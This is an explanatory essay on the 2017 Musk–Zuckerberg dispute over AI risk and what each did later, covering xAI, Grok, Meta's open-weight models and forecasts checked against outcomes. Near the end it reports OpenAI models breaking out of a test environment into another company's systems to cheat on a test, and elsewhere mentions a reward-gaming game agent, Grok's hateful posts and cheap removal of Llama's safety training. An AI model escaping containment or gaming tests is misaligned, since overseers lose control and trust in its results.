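# The 2017 Musk–Zuckerberg dispute over AI doom, and what each man did afterwards

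## The exchange of July 2017 and what each man was claiming

In July 2017 Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg disagreed in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. Musk told a meeting of US state governors that it did, and that government should regulate AI before anything went badly wrong. Eight days later Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Both men have since directed their companies to build advanced AI.

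Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and Neuralink, a start-up developing ways to connect brains to computers. He was also co-chairman of the AI laboratory OpenAI, according to The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017). By then he had been warning about AI for three years. In August 2014 he tweeted a recommendation of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Metz's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (New York Times, 2018). That year he also compared AI developers to people who summon demons they think they can control, and in 2015 he signed a letter about the danger of an AI arms race, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. Also in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks to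 humanity's survival, and helped found OpenAI, which aimed to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. He presented the laboratory then as an alternative to sitting on the sidelines or encouraging regulatory oversight, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says All Advanced AI Development Should Be Regulated*, but by 2017 he was encouraging oversight as well.

Zuckerberg ran Facebook, which had 2 billion users and renamed itself Meta in 2021. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) that his researchers were building programs that recognise voices and faces. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most modern AI, led their lab. Zuckerberg had already told Wired that talk of AI as a huge danger "seems far-fetched to me", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog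 of EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and it can fail in mundane ways. Metz describes an OpenAI system that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles and ramming walls and other boats. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term belongs to later debates, and neither man used it in the 2017 exchange.

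### From the governors' meeting to the earnings call

On 15 July, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Rhode Island, Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked Musk whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs. Musk said he expected robots to do everything better than people and admitted he did not know what to do about it. His larger worry was that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", according to the transcript that e-Discovery Team published as *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He argued that cars, aircraft, medicines and food had hurt some people when they went wrong, but never society as a whole. He wanted regulators to make every company building AI slow down, "pause and make sure this is safe", and go ahead only once the regulators were satisfied.

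Musk imagined an AI that provokes a war to boost defence investments, using fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases, according to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. Some of the politicians in the room doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. According to KPBS, Musk answered that government should first gain "insight" into the state of research, and that people would be afraid once they understood it.

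Zuckerberg spoke on 23 July, during a Facebook Live broadcast from his backyard in Palo Alto, while he waited for some meat to smoke. A viewer had written that Musk's "largest fear for future was AI" and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg read the question aloud, according to Clifford's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*. His answer did not name Musk, as the NZ Herald pointed out, but he criticised "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and the question made it clear that he meant Musk. The fullest text of the answer is in International Business Times' *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'*. It includes a concession that most retellings drop, that people can use technology for good or bad and "need to be careful" about what they build. Zuckerberg also criticised "people who are arguing for slowing down the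 process of building AI", a more specific target than doom-mongering.

Two days later, a Twitter user named Darren Cunningham tagged Musk in a post that linked to a business-journal story and said Zuckerberg "blasts" Musk's warnings. Musk replied, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user asked him to write up some strong arguments for the sceptics, Musk answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*).

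The talk with "Mark" was probably a dinner. Metz reported in 2018 that Zuckerberg, who thought Musk was behaving like an alarmist, had invited him to his home on 19 November 2014, along with LeCun, a second researcher from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. The Facebook side tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. He did not budge, and LeCun remembered him telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so the link to the tweet is an inference, but it is the one conversation between them on the subject that anyone has described. (A few weeks afterwards Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving car.)

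On the evening of 25 July, Zuckerberg congratulated his researchers on winning a best-paper award at a computer-vision conference, and wrote about what such work could do for healthcare and self-driving cars. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read the post as an answer to Musk's "limited" remark. The paper, by researchers at Cornell, Tsinghua University and Facebook, was about "densely connected" neural networks, and it won one of the conference's two top prizes, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's first AI research paper wins prestigious machine learning award*. The prize is decent evidence that Facebook employed good computer-vision researchers, but it has very little to do with whether a future superintelligence would be safe.

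Musk softened his position on Tesla's earnings call of 2 August. He said that government should have insight into anything that puts the public at risk, that insight "is different from oversight", and that rules could come later. He also said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and he complained of "straw man" versions of his view. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed the remarks in full. His complaint is about half fair. Musk had never proposed stopping AI for good, and in July he had also said that insight should come before rules. But he had told the governors that regulators should make companies pause and slow down, and Zuckerberg had objected to slowing down.

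### The two arguments

Musk's case to the governors comes apart into these steps:

1. Regulation usually follows harm. Bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and years later an agency appears.
2. Society survived this with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because the harm fell on some people and left civilization standing.
3. AI could harm civilization as a whole, and after that it would be too late to write rules.
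4. Companies will not hold back on their own, because a competitor that builds AI will "crush" one that doesn't.
5. So government should act early, and on all of them at once.

Nearly everything hangs on the claim that AI could harm civilization as a whole, and Musk gave the governors little support for it. He cited his own "exposure to the most cutting edge AI", which they had no means of checking, and a story about a war. The point about competition needs no superintelligence at all: companies in a race may skimp on safety whether the danger is extinction or a defective product. (It is also an odd passage to reread now that Musk has an AI company of his own. "You don't want to be crushed," he told the governors, "so I guess we need to build it too.")

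Zuckerberg's case, from the backyard:

1. AI already helps doctors diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and over the next five to ten years it will bring many more improvements.
2. Car accidents are a leading cause of death, and self-driving cars will be safer than human drivers.
3. Slowing AI down would delay these gains.
4. So anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and cannot do so in good conscience.

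There is a real point in here that Musk did not answer in 2017. If a technology saves lives, a year's delay costs lives, and whoever asks for the delay owes an account of what it buys. But the conclusion is about people who are "against AI", and Musk wanted it slower and supervised. Nor does a cost settle the matter until someone weighs it against the chance of catastrophe. Zuckerberg offered no estimate of that chance. He said he didn't understand the doomsday scenarios, which is a report about Zuckerberg. (He made much the same complaint about doom in an essay in 2026.)

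The two men do flatly contradict each other about when rules should come, and both used aeroplanes as an example. Zuckerberg had told Wired, in the passage that EVANNEX quotes, that nobody rushed to regulate aeroplanes before working out how they would fly. Musk asked the governors whether anyone would now like to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and take a chance on manufacturers cutting corners. Both points fit the history of aviation, in which flight came first, then crashes, then regulators. The two men disagree about whether AI allows that order, because people would have to be able to write rules after the first really bad accident.

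On much of the rest they were talking about different things. Musk feared future systems with general abilities beyond any human's, while Zuckerberg was defending narrow systems, each built for one job such as reading a scan or steering a car. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg disagree* (2017), published that April, had already attributed their quarrel partly to different ideas of what counts as "AI". Musk did not dispute the benefits of narrow systems. He used them to sell cars, and on a Tesla earnings call in 2018 he scolded the press for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent, which is almost exactly Zuckerberg's argument. But Zuckerberg could reasonably take Musk's warnings to cover narrow systems too, because Musk's speech to the governors did not distinguish the software he wanted to slow from the software in a Tesla.

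### What AI researchers said in 2017

Most researchers whom reporters called sided against Musk. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was one of several experts in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He thought the existential threat distracted from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and said "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that the people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Subbarao Kambhampati, head of the field's main professional association, called the takeover scenarios "rather far-fetched" in Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*.

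Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed with Musk, and disagreed with Zuckerberg, that government should start regulating AI at once, but his reasons differed from Musk's. He had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, and most of them expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another fifty years, so he saw no emergency. He wanted rules for the "stupid AI" of 2017 because of its biased algorithms, its threat to privacy and its use in autonomous weapons.

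Brooks's jibe was not true of everyone. In January 2017 Musk had sat on a nine-person panel on superintelligence at a conference in Asilomar, California, with working AI researchers such as Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind laboratory and Bart Selman of Cornell. Asked whether superintelligence was possible, every panellist said yes except Musk, who said "No" and got a laugh because everybody knew he believed it was. Hassabis later told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and that the field should use the calm years to prepare. There was also some reason to doubt the long timelines, since top researchers had expected a machine to need another decade to master the board game Go, and LeCun called such a machine unlikely two weeks before DeepMind revealed one in January 2016.

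### The predictions against the record

Zuckerberg predicted that "in the next five to 10 years" AI would deliver "so many improvements in the quality of our lives" (Axios, 2017). He also said self-driving cars were "going to be safer than people driving cars", Fox News reported. The window he gave runs from 2022 to 2027, so most of it has passed.

On cars, he was right that AI would reduce crashes, at least for one company in a handful of places. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Companies then had to report even trivial scrapes involving driverless cars, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read 736 crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police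 in each case. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The researchers' judgments are subjective, but at the human rate Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes, so they would have had to wrongly exclude more than 130 to erase the difference. Results vary by city. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

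Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The IIHS researchers found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, though both analyses depend on Waymo's mileage counts. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can make the same comparison for them. Analysts also noted in Quartz (2026) that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Zuckerberg had talked of eliminating car accidents as a cause of death, but in the areas and years that the IIHS researchers studied, people drove about 222 billion miles, more than four thousand for each driverless Waymo mile.

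AI has progressed further in diagnosis than in driving, at least in tests. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its MAI-DxO system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). The 21 generalist doctors in the comparison correctly diagnosed 19.9%, but Microsoft had barred them from using textbooks and search engines or consulting colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). Doctors at work can do all of these, so the comparison probably overstates the system's advantage.

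A study in Science by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center came closer to actual patient care than tests on case records. In a real-world test covering 76 emergency-room cases, an AI model giving a second opinion diagnosed better than doctors did (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The ability Zuckerberg predicted therefore exists, but better diagnoses in a study don't yet show that patients in general get better care.

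None of this refutes Musk, who agreed in August 2017 that AI had "great benefits". It is relevant to Zuckerberg's premise that supervision would mean losing the gains. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report their crashes since 2014, federal regulators have required reports since 2021, and Waymo built its record under both rules. This history also partly supports Musk's premise that regulation follows harm, since the federal order came three years after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The reporting rules are a fair example of the "insight" Musk asked for, though a patchy one, because companies still don't have to report their mileage, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

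But Musk himself listed cars among the things that society can regulate late and survive. His central claim was about a harm that leaves no second chance, and it remains untested. He attached no date to it in 2017, so nine years without a catastrophe are little evidence against it and no evidence for it. Brooks made a version of this objection in 2018 to the writer Sam Harris, another prominent figure worried about AI, when he implied that no one could prove such arguments right or wrong. That is true of the catastrophe itself, at least until it happens. But people can check the steps leading up to it as they occur, such as whether competition pushes AI companies to build faster than they think safe, and whether governments write rules before a disaster or after one.

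## Musk: from warnings to an AI company of his own

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, seven months after his speech to the governors. He cited a conflict with his job at Tesla, which was also developing AI. A lawsuit he later brought against OpenAI, which reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, revealed a more complicated story. In 2016 he had written to a colleague at Neuralink that DeepMind was "moving very fast", that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and that making it a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Before leaving, he asked for 51% of the shares in a new for-profit arm and a majority of the board seats. According to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, he left only after Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other leaders, refused. Legum writes as an opponent of Musk, but the email is in Musk's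 own words.

Musk testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding", which it used to create an $800 billion company. The jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. So the verdict settles nothing about whether OpenAI broke its promises, or about why Musk sued. The emails are better evidence of his motives, and they fit two readings. Someone who feared what Google would do with its lead would want OpenAI to move fast under his own control, and so would someone who simply wanted to win. They fit badly with a principled objection to AI for profit. (So does his own company. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a form of company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit, and had dropped that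 status by May 2024.)

### The letter and the company

On 9 March 2023 Musk registered X.AI in Nevada, with himself as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank he had helped to fund, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that he signed.

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" and wrote that decisions about it "must not be delegated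 to unelected tech leaders".

Musk signed the call for a six-month pause as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. The public learned about X.AI on 14 April, when its Nevada filing surfaced (IndustryWeek, *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company*, 2023). That month the Financial Times also reported that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project. He announced the company, now called xAI, on 12 July, ten weeks before a six-month pause would have ended. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member with a rival start-up, Inflection AI, said he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up their own work (Metz and McBride, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, 2023).

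Musk did not break the letter's terms, since his new company had no model and so nothing to pause. But a halt at the leading laboratories would have helped his company catch up. The dates do not fit the account that he joined the race only after failing to stop it, though they don't prove bad faith. Registering a company costs little, and he may have wanted the pause while hedging against its failure.

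### What he said xAI was for

On launch day, Musk told two members of Congress in an online discussion that he would "press pause" on superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything", if he could. A pause did not seem realistic to him, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. He did not want to program morality into it, because someone would have to choose whose morality, and he thought a system built around a moral code could flip to the opposite of that code. He wanted a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity".

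He has a point about whose morality to use, and a system that cares about the truth might be easier to supervise than one that has learned to deceive. The rest of the argument is weak. Dazed (2023) objected that humans are very curious about nature but have still wiped out entire species. An AI that found people interesting might keep a few thousand of them and use the rest of the planet for something else. Musk also compares humanity only with its absence, but a superintelligence could compare it with anything else it might make or study with the same resources. Developers would also still face the alignment problem of giving the system the right kind of curiosity.

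Two days later he gave competition as another reason. Dang and Hu (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* that he wanted a "good AGI" as an alternative to those of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the range of intellectual work a human can.) He said competition keeps companies honest, according to a summary of the talk in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* that one of his engineers, Kyle Kosic, called monopolization by a couple of entities the biggest danger of AI. In 2017 Musk had told the governors that competition kept companies from being careful. A monopoly and a race can both be dangerous, but he did not explain why one more competitor would make the race safer.

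### Grok, Colossus and SpaceX

xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023 and built it into Twitter, which Musk had renamed X. The company then put up a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. By September 2024 it had the computing power of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which made it the largest AI data centre in the world at the time, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its successor, Colossus 2, can supply about 946 megawatts to its computers, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. It led Epoch AI's power ranking in September 2026. By November a site that Amazon and Anthropic run in New Carlisle had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The estimates are too rough to be sure of the order.

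Musk merged xAI with X in March 2025. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. SpaceX renamed it SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers.

Grok's failures bear on Musk's promise of a safer AI. On 4 July 2025, after complaining that Grok's answers were too liberal, Musk announced an improved version. On 8 July, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. The timing suggests that the change caused the posts. If so, xAI tried to correct one bias and produced something much worse. xAI said it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). On 9 July,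 Musk presented Grok 4 as "the smartest AI in the world".

From December 2025, users got Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. In January 2026, X let only paying subscribers generate images in Grok's replies, but left image generation free in Grok's own app and on its website. Both episodes are evidence about whether xAI tests a product before release and whether its training produces the behaviour the company wants, but neither involved an AI escaping human control.

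### "Join the club"

In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, told Musk that he had once sounded worried about killer robots and now seemed relaxed. He replied that he saw no way to stop AI, so he had decided to "look on the bright side". He said he had declined to take part in AI for a long time, then created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had "more or less a monopoly" at the time. Anthropic grew out of OpenAI and now leads the field, so creating OpenAI had sped AI up, which "wasn't really my intention". He concluded that one could "be sad about it or join the club", according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

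The history is a little too favorable to Musk. He may not have meant to speed up the whole AI field, but in 2016 he complained that OpenAI lacked urgency.

He also said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. In July 2023 he had said that he would press pause if he could. So he had changed his view of what is desirable as well as what is possible. His new reason resembles Zuckerberg's in 2017, and he likewise did not weigh the abundance against the chance of extinction.

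As a safeguard, Musk proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Government would act only if a company flagged a problem that the developer was not addressing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to delay a competitor, or to go easy on one that will soon review them. A review just before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during development. In the week of the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems to cheat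 on an internal test.

In 2017 Musk wanted regulators to hold companies back until satisfied that AI was safe. He later thought it "quite difficult" for an official without deep technical knowledge to judge whether a model should be released.

A few weeks later Musk spoke to Cursor's staff for the first time. Five unnamed insiders described the meeting to The Information, which published the account in Kay's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'* summarised that report. Musk reportedly told staff that Grok had fallen behind, that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) asked why it matters who builds it first if nobody will be able to control it.

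One answer, which none of the insiders is reported as giving, is that an AI might keep the values its developer gave it even after the developer has lost control. If so, the first developer's choices could matter enormously, just as how parents raise their children still matters after the children are grown and beyond their control. This is more or less Musk's 2023 idea of growing an AI "in a good way". The argument depends, however, on xAI being unusually good at instilling values.

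### His forecasts and his odds

Musk has put dates on his predictions far more often since 2017:

- In mid-2022 he tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, according to Fortune (2022). That date has not come.
- In July 2023 he expected superintelligence within five or six years, so by 2028 or 2029.
- In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, as Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported. A month later, asked when AGI would come, he answered "Next year". Gizmodo (2025) counted that as a miss in the last weeks of 2025, and reported that he now thought xAI might get there in 2026.
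- In January 2026, at Davos, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity together in five years, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026).
- In July 2026 he again gave about five years for AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence, and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten.

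His short-range forecasts have been too early so far. Critics in Fortune thought his 2022 forecast misled the public about "how far we still have to go", but it has held up better than their criticism, and 2029 now looks much less eccentric than it did then. The Davos forecast will be hard to judge, because models already outdo nearly everyone at some intellectual work but still fall short of skilled professionals at other work.

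He has been vaguer about catastrophe. In July 2023 he said that a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but that the chance of a bad one was "not 0%". A Windows Central headline about his April 2024 forecast put the chance of AI ending humanity at 20%. When Minton Beddoes quoted his earlier odds of 10 to 20% in 2026, he said only that the risk was "not zero". When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He has not explained how he arrived at any of these figures, so they are best read as a measure of how worried he was.

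### Does the argument for taking part hold up?

The claim that AI cannot be stopped does not by itself justify Musk building it, just as being unable to stop burglary does not justify committing it. His company would also have to speed up the AI race only slightly, be safer than its rivals, or give him influence that he uses for safety. If it speeds up the race a lot, its safety advantage and his influence would have to make up for that.

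Even Musk's premise that the AI race can't be stopped is weaker than he makes it sound. The laboratories ignored the 2023 letter, which is evidence that polite requests don't work. But the race is hard to stop partly because people who think it unstoppable keep joining it, and Musk had registered his company before anyone could know how the laboratories would respond to the letter.

The best argument that Musk has not sped up AI much is that Grok has mostly followed other companies' models. He said in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around", and he testified in the OpenAI trial that xAI had partly trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A company that copies the leaders does not push them very hard. But his data centres have probably sped up Anthropic, which he calls the leader. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists it as a user of Colossus 2 from June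 2026. It might have found some of that capacity elsewhere, but large data centres take time to build and need a great deal of electricity. Musk admits that founding OpenAI accelerated AI, and he has offered no reason to expect a different result from xAI.

Safety is the weakest part of Musk's argument, and the part the Cursor speech relies on most. It looked respectable in 2023, because xAI had taken on Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, and Musk had worried about the subject for longer than most of his competitors. Since then the company has had the Grok failures, and outside safety ratings have not favoured it. All eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026, so whatever care they brought is no longer a reason for confidence.

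The best argument for Musk having his own AI company is the influence it gives him. The owner of a frontier lab can offer to submit his models for review, or to slow down if others do, and a bystander can't. Musk also backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, when he had a company it could have covered, and posted "Dario is right" in September 2026 after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. But he already had considerable influence before xAI, with the governors' attention and a leading position at OpenAI. When he proposed peer review, xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats. The Economist remarked that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", and so does his move from favoring regulators to favoring peer review. That preference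 is not new, since he suggested an industry body on the day he launched xAI, but it dates from about the time he first had an AI company of his own that could be regulated.

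## Zuckerberg: from open models to superintelligence

Zuckerberg already had an AI laboratory when he argued with Musk in 2017. By 2023 its researchers were building large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He gave those models away, while OpenAI kept its best ones to itself, and defended this as good business for Meta and the safest course for everyone. Since 2025 he has said that Meta is building superintelligence, and he has become more selective about which models Meta gives away.

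### What open weights are

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and they determine how the model responds. A developer that opens the weights publishes them, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, look inside it and train it further. Users still don't get everything that went into making the model, as *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) points out about one of Meta's latest releases. That is one reason people object when Meta calls such models "open source".

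A closed model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, and fix or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of that, because the copies sit on machines it knows nothing about. Safety training doesn't protect a published model either, because it only adjusts those weights, and more training can undo it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

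In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, under a licence that barred commercial use. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading. That July Meta published Llama 2 and allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a different language model. The user limit affected few companies besides Meta's largest rivals. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, in July. With Llama 3.1, Meta kept the 700 million limit but let developers train other models on the output, provided they put "Llama" in the new models' names.

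### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg published a letter with Llama 3.1, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. His safety argument in it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can do harm by accident, or because somebody uses it to do harm. Accidents range from bad health advice to a system that copies itself or pursues some goal at humanity's expense.
2. Accidents make up "the majority of concerns people have around AI", including most of the catastrophic ones. Open models are safer on this front because outsiders can examine them, as they do with open-source software.
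3. As for deliberate harm, what matters is whether a model gives a criminal more than a search engine already does, and Meta tests for that before release.
4. Individuals may one day use AI to invent new kinds of harm. Governments and large institutions will then have models of the same generation and far more computing power, so they can keep small bad actors in check.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. Programmers can read source code line by line, and when they find a fault, users install the corrected version. Nobody can read a model's 405 billion numbers that way. Researchers do learn things from open models that they couldn't learn from closed ones, which helps safety. But any fault they find stays in every copy whose owner neglects to replace it or prefers the faulty version.

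Zuckerberg was frank about the commercial motive. For years Apple had restricted what his company could build on iPhones, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He also wrote that giving Llama away "doesn't undercut our revenue", because Meta, unlike the closed laboratories, did not make its money by selling access to its models.

He worked hardest to answer the objection that open release hands American models to China. He replied that China's spies would steal closed models anyway, since the weights fit on a thumb drive, and that closing models would mostly shut out start-ups and universities. That is a decent answer about the Chinese state, but it does not cover the many people who could never steal a model and can easily download an open one. The letter also had a political purpose. According to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, some advocates of open models,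 among them the Meta board member Marc Andreessen, feared that the US government was preparing to outlaw such models and leave a small cartel in charge.

### Superintelligence "in sight"

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Meta advertised a high place on a popular chatbot ranking, but it had used an experimental version tuned for conversation to get it, and the released version did much worse. Meta also postponed the largest model in the family. In June, according to Claw Times, it invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. PPC Land puts the investment at $14.8 billion. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. VentureBeat wrote that Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google and Apple with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in one case reportedly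 a billion.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg explained the purpose in a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He gave no examples of this self-improvement, so readers could not judge the claim, and he did not define superintelligence. Some of the benefits he promised, such as help with being a better friend, sound like things a good assistant could provide without being smarter than people.

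In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". A year later he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, noted that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough jump in capabilities might make open release unsafe. Still, in 2024 he had treated the possibility of runaway AI as a reason for openness, since outsiders would catch the accidents. He did not say why he now saw the dangers of superintelligence as a reason to hold models back.

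Money may have been part of the reason. Griffin and Wagner report that the new unit prioritised models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. Giving Llama away had cost Meta little while it wasn't charging for its models, but that would no longer be true once it did. Caution and commercial interest were both reasons to close the models in 2025, and we can't tell from the letter alone which mattered more.

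### The Muse models, closed and then partly open

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed, saying only that it hoped to open later versions. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. It released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) called the licence a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". The same day Meta promised to open a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

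Meta kept the promise on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the model Zuckerberg had promised. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It runs on two of Apple's high-end desktop computers, so a private person who can afford them can use it at home without a company monitoring them.

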